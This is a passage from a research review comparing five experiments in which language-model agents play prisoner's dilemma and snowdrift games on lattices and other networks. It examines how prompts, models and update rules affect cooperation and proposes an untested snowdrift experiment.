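The prompt makes these results hard to apply to competing firms' agents. Han and colleagues wanted to know whether models could stand in for people in experiments. They told the model first to pretend to be a human in a laboratory, then to get as many points as it could, and they allowed only a one-letter answer. A firm would give its agent only the instruction about points.

In a smaller test, the researchers surrounded a model with four scripted cooperators and replaced them with defectors in stages until one cooperator was left. GPT-4 cooperated readily at first and mostly defected by the end, so it was doing what its neighbours did. The paper is inconsistent about which of the other models did the same. In the snowdrift game, copying neighbours would be the opposite of best response. An agent with eight defecting neighbours would defect too, so universal defection, which best responders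 always leave, could last.

### Llama 4 on a 625-player lattice

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran the largest of the five experiments, with 625 agents on the Spanish pupils' lattice and 604 on the pupils' heterogeneous network. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 7 and S = P = 0, so the temptation *r* was exactly 1. In each round, an agent saw only its own and its neighbours' choices and earnings from the previous round, which is enough information for a best responder or an imitator.

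If half the players on this lattice cooperated at first and every player then best-responded at the same time, a cooperator would keep cooperating only if none of its four neighbours had cooperated. The share of cooperators would drop to (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, and stay there.

The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the lattice and got very different levels of cooperation, with Qwen3 32B the most cooperative. They continued with Llama 4 because its average level of cooperation was closest to the pupils'. Because they had chosen the model for that match, they could not count that match as a finding, so they looked for agreement in finer detail.

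Llama 4 agents cooperated in 29.1 percent of their choices on the lattice and 31.4 percent on the heterogeneous network. When the researchers reshuffled the links every round, the figures were 23.8 and 36.1 percent. Cooperation was thus about 5 percentage points higher with fixed neighbours on the lattice, but about 5 points lower on the heterogeneous network. With so few runs, these results are not evidence that fixed links or a particular kind of network consistently increase cooperation.

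The agents' inconsistency partly explains why clusters did not help them. On the lattice, an agent changed its action in 42 percent of rounds. Switches into and out of cooperation must roughly balance, so about 21 percent of all choices were switches from cooperation to defection. Since only 29 percent of choices were cooperative, an agent that had just cooperated went on to defect about 72 percent of the time. The same calculation gives about half for the pupils. Unless agents inside a cluster behaved very differently from the rest, nine cooperators in a block would almost never all cooperate again in the next round.

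Agents also differed little from one another. The standard deviation of their individual cooperation rates on the lattice was 6.9 points, compared with 17 among the pupils. Chance would have produced about 6.4 points if every agent had cooperated independently with the same probability in each of 51 rounds. But the agents' choices did depend on what their neighbours had done, often more strongly than the pupils' did. On the lattice, agents that had just defected became more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated, whereas pupils who had just defected became less likely to.

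Closely matching the average human curve is a weak test. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced some of the language models on the lattice with agents that chose at random. The gap between the simulated and human curves was smallest when 60 percent of the agents were random, about half as large as when none were.

The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own earnings, as an owner might, but also told it that its neighbours were human. They report that telling agents this substantially changed their behaviour. Firms' agents dealing with other firms' agents would have no reason to believe their neighbours were human, so it is uncertain whether they would cooperate more or less than these figures suggest.

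### Personalities and hubs

Qiu ran 50 agents on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and assigned each agent one of 16 Myers–Briggs personalities. Agents chose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour. For each choice, the prompt described both agents' personalities, the payoffs, the pair's earlier moves and the share of the agent's neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. It set no goal beyond acting in character.

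The table gives the share of links on which both agents cooperated over 20 rounds. The prisoner's dilemma had T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the snowdrift game had T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, which makes *r* two thirds.

| Graph | Local clustering | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, 4 links each | 0.09 | 48% | 57% |
| Small-world, little rewiring | 0.34 | 46% | 48% |
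| Small-world, heavy rewiring | 0.14 | 37% | 44% |
| Scale-free | 0.26 | 42% | 50% |

The regular graph did best in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it also beat both small-world graphs with two other random seeds and with populations of 100 and 300. But the gap is modest. The regular graph's lead over the heavily rewired graph was 4 to 11 points, while its own result ranged from 48 to 65 percent across the three seeds.

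Qiu argues that tightly clustered neighbourhoods protect cooperators and that long-distance shortcuts let defection in. The clustering figures don't support this. The regular graph has the least clustering of the four, at 0.09, and the lightly rewired small-world graph did slightly worse despite having nearly four times as much clustering and longer paths between agents. A square grid with four neighbours per agent would have a clustering of 0, and a ring with four neighbours would have 0.5, so 0.09 suggests that the regular graph is a random graph in which every agent has four links, rather than a lattice. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether lattices favour cooperation.

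Removing the line about what the neighbours had done from the prompt reduced mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to between 23 and 25 percent on every graph. The differences between graphs disappeared, so the graph had affected behaviour only through that line. In separate games between pairs, removing the record of earlier moves left cooperation at 49 percent, so the agents were not reciprocating. Removing all personality information cut cooperation to 7 percent.

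Personality also explains the study's best-known result. On the scale-free graph, Qiu gave the five best-connected agents, or hubs, either a caring personality that values harmony or a commanding one that dislikes weakness. Mutual cooperation was 67.5 percent with caring hubs, 28 percent with commanding hubs, and 44 percent when personalities were random. Caring hubs thus raised mutual cooperation by about 24 points over random personalities, but with the other two seeds the increases were 14 and 6 points.

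Some of that effect is direct, because the hubs are part of a large share of the links. Qiu's agents never saw what their neighbours earned, so the rest did not come from agents copying a high-earning neighbour. An owner could still conclude that the best-connected agent's instructions matter more than any other agent's.

### What the snowdrift results look like

Of these studies, Qiu's networked snowdrift game is the closest to the 2005 model, so it is worth comparing with best response. Best responders who choose separately for each neighbour settle on one cooperator per link if they take turns. If they move simultaneously, as Qiu's agents did, they can alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but they would then spend equal numbers of rounds in each.

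The payoffs show how often both agents on a link defected. A link pays its two agents a total of 6 points if at least one of them cooperates and nothing otherwise, so agents with four links each can average at most 12. On the regular graph, agents averaged 11.14, which means that both defected on only about 7 percent of links. Both cooperated on 57 percent, so they were clearly not best-responding, but in this game frequent cooperation pays the group nearly as well as best-responding does.

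The same agents, playing in pairs, cooperated at similar rates in all three games (49 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 53 percent in both the snowdrift game and the stag hunt), although the best reply to a given action differs across the games. Their cooperation looks like a default set by the personality text.

### When researchers supply the update rule

*Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role than the studies above, where it decides each move. Each of the 40 agents has a propensity to cooperate, which a formula adjusts after every round. The formula weights imitation of neighbours with higher payoffs at 40 percent, the agent's own payoff at 35 percent, and advice from Llama 3.3 70B at 25 percent. The advice also directly influences each move.

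On a small-world graph, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma peaked at 80 percent with this formula and at 55 percent when the language model's advice alone adjusted the propensities. Each figure comes from a single run. Over ten runs, cooperation in the final rounds averaged 60.8 percent with the formula and 59.6 percent without it, a difference well within chance. The ten runs support the claim that the formula makes cooperation fluctuate more, which raises the peak even when the average is the same, but they don't support the claim that it increases average cooperation.

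Nor did imitation sustain the cooperation. When agents followed only the imitation rule, cooperation ended at 11 percent, far below the 49 percent of agents that acted at random. The part of the formula that uses an agent's own payoff pushes much harder towards cooperation, because it raises the propensity to cooperate after any high payoff, even one that the agent earned by defecting. It pulls the propensity towards these targets:

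| What happened with every neighbour | Payoff per neighbour | Target propensity to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defected, neighbours cooperated | 5 | 0.92 |
| Everyone cooperated | 3 | 0.69 |
| Everyone defected | 1 | 0.31 |
| Agent cooperated, neighbours defected | 0 | 0.17 |

An agent that exploits all its neighbours therefore becomes more cooperative. An owner who saw defection work that well would make the agent less cooperative, so this part of the formula is a poor model of competing firms.

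The formula also explains why the choice of game made so little difference to cooperation. De Curtò and de Zarzà ran the snowdrift game with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, where *r* is one half. Cooperation ended at 61.5 percent, compared with 60 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 64 percent in a stag hunt. In a well-mixed population under standard dynamics, it would be 50 percent in the snowdrift game and zero in the prisoner's dilemma.

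The researchers also compared three graphs. Final cooperation was 60 percent on the small-world graph, 55 percent on a random graph and 46 percent on a scale-free one. It had been about 68 percent on all three just before step 30, when the researchers set the propensities of six agents to zero. The graph may have affected how well the population recovered, but one run per graph is too few to tell.

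*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) uses selection as the update rule. Each of 50 GPT-4o agents follows a strategy written as a prompt in English, French or Hindi. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a graph, and the prompts replicate and mutate over 100 generations. This resembles a market in which the agents' owners copy and adjust each other's prompts.

Cooperation persisted on every graph and in every language. It was highest on scale-free graphs and fluctuated widely on the star and the complete graph. If prompts spread between neighbours, one change at the centre of a star could reach every agent. Hindi populations moved towards defection, French ones were the most volatile, and English ones kept a balanced mix of strategies.

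The survival of cooperation is notable because GPT-4o agents in an earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ended up defecting. Those agents played a donation game without direct reciprocity, and the paper raises the question of whether direct reciprocity or a different network would change the result. The newer study has both repeated play and a network, so their effects can't be separated, and repetition alone could explain the difference.

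### Why the studies disagree

Each study seems to favour a different structure:

| | Han and colleagues | Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Qiu | De Curtò and de Zarzà | *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Llama 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
| Agents | 8 or 25 | 604 or 625 | 50 to 300 | 40 to 80 | 50 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Border with snowdrift, *r* = 1 | Prisoner's dilemma; snowdrift, *r* = 2/3; stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma; snowdrift, *r* = 1/2; stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
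| Instruction | Act as a human and get many points | Maximise own earnings among humans | Act in character | Maximise long-run payoff | A strategy that evolves |
| What changes behaviour | The model | The model | The model | Mostly a formula | Selection of prompts |
| Most cooperation | Shuffled neighbours, for GPT-4 | No consistent pattern | Regular graph | Small-world graph | Scale-free graphs |

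The update rule accounts for part of the disagreement. Scale-free graphs did best where successful prompts could spread, as models of imitation predict. Hubs brought no general advantage where the language model itself chose each move. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qiu's scale-free graph did worse than the regular one, and Llama 4 cooperated only 2 points more on the heterogeneous network than on the lattice. De Curtò and de Zarzà's low result for the scale-free graph doesn't fit this pattern, but imitation is only one part of their formula and the result comes from a single run.

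The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of graph. On the regular graph, mutual cooperation was 48 percent with Qiu's Llama model, 14 percent with a small Gemma model and 6 percent with a small Qwen model. Gemma cooperated most on the scale-free graph, so the ranking of graphs also changed with the model. In de Curtò and de Zarzà's system, replacing Llama with DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B cut final cooperation from 60 to 34 percent, although the model's advice had only a quarter of the weight in the formula.

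Prompts had some of the largest effects. In the main run of Qiu's experiments, cooperation was 11 points higher on the best graph than on the worst. Removing one line about the neighbours from the prompt lowered cooperation by 24 points on the regular graph, and removing the personalities lowered it by 42 points in games between pairs. Anyone who compares two graphs using different prompts or models will mostly measure the effects of the prompts and models.

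The models' age is another reason to be cautious about the levels of cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, and Willis and colleagues report that newer models tend to produce worse collective outcomes than older ones when agents put their own gain first. GPT-4's readiness to cooperate with strangers in 2024 may be weak evidence of how a current model would behave when its owner tells it to maximise profit.

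### The missing snowdrift experiment

None of the studies reviewed here varied *r* in a snowdrift game on a lattice. The two that included the snowdrift game each used a single value of *r* and no lattice. The central prediction of Sysi-Aho and colleagues, that cooperation falls in steps as the temptation rises but never disappears, therefore remains untested on language models. None of the studies used a current frontier model.

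Researchers could run a first test without a lattice. If an agent with eight neighbours sees only the last round and treats its neighbours alike, there are 18 possible situations, because the agent either cooperated or defected and between zero and eight of its neighbours cooperated. Presenting each situation to a model 100 times at *r* = 0.2, 0.8 and 0.95 would take 5,400 calls, compared with nearly 32,000 for a single 51-round run on the 625-player lattice.

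The answers would separate the main possibilities:

| Kind of agent | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responder | Cooperates if at most 6 neighbours do | Cooperates if at most 1 does | Cooperates only if none do |
| Conditional cooperator | Cooperates if enough neighbours do | Same | Same |
| Agent with a fixed default | Ignores its neighbours | Same | Same |

Ordinary software could then use the measured probabilities to simulate a lattice of any size, with agents revising their choices simultaneously or in turn. The simulation would leave out longer memories, differences between owners' instructions and any tendency of copies of a model to make the same random choice, so researchers would have to check it against a smaller run with real agents.

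The most informative of the 18 situations is the one in which the agent and all eight neighbours have just defected. The guaranteed minimum of one cooperator in nine depends on the agent switching to cooperation there. The switch can be delayed, since an agent that switches one time in ten will still do so after about ten turns. But if agents never switch, a population in which everyone defects will stay that way.
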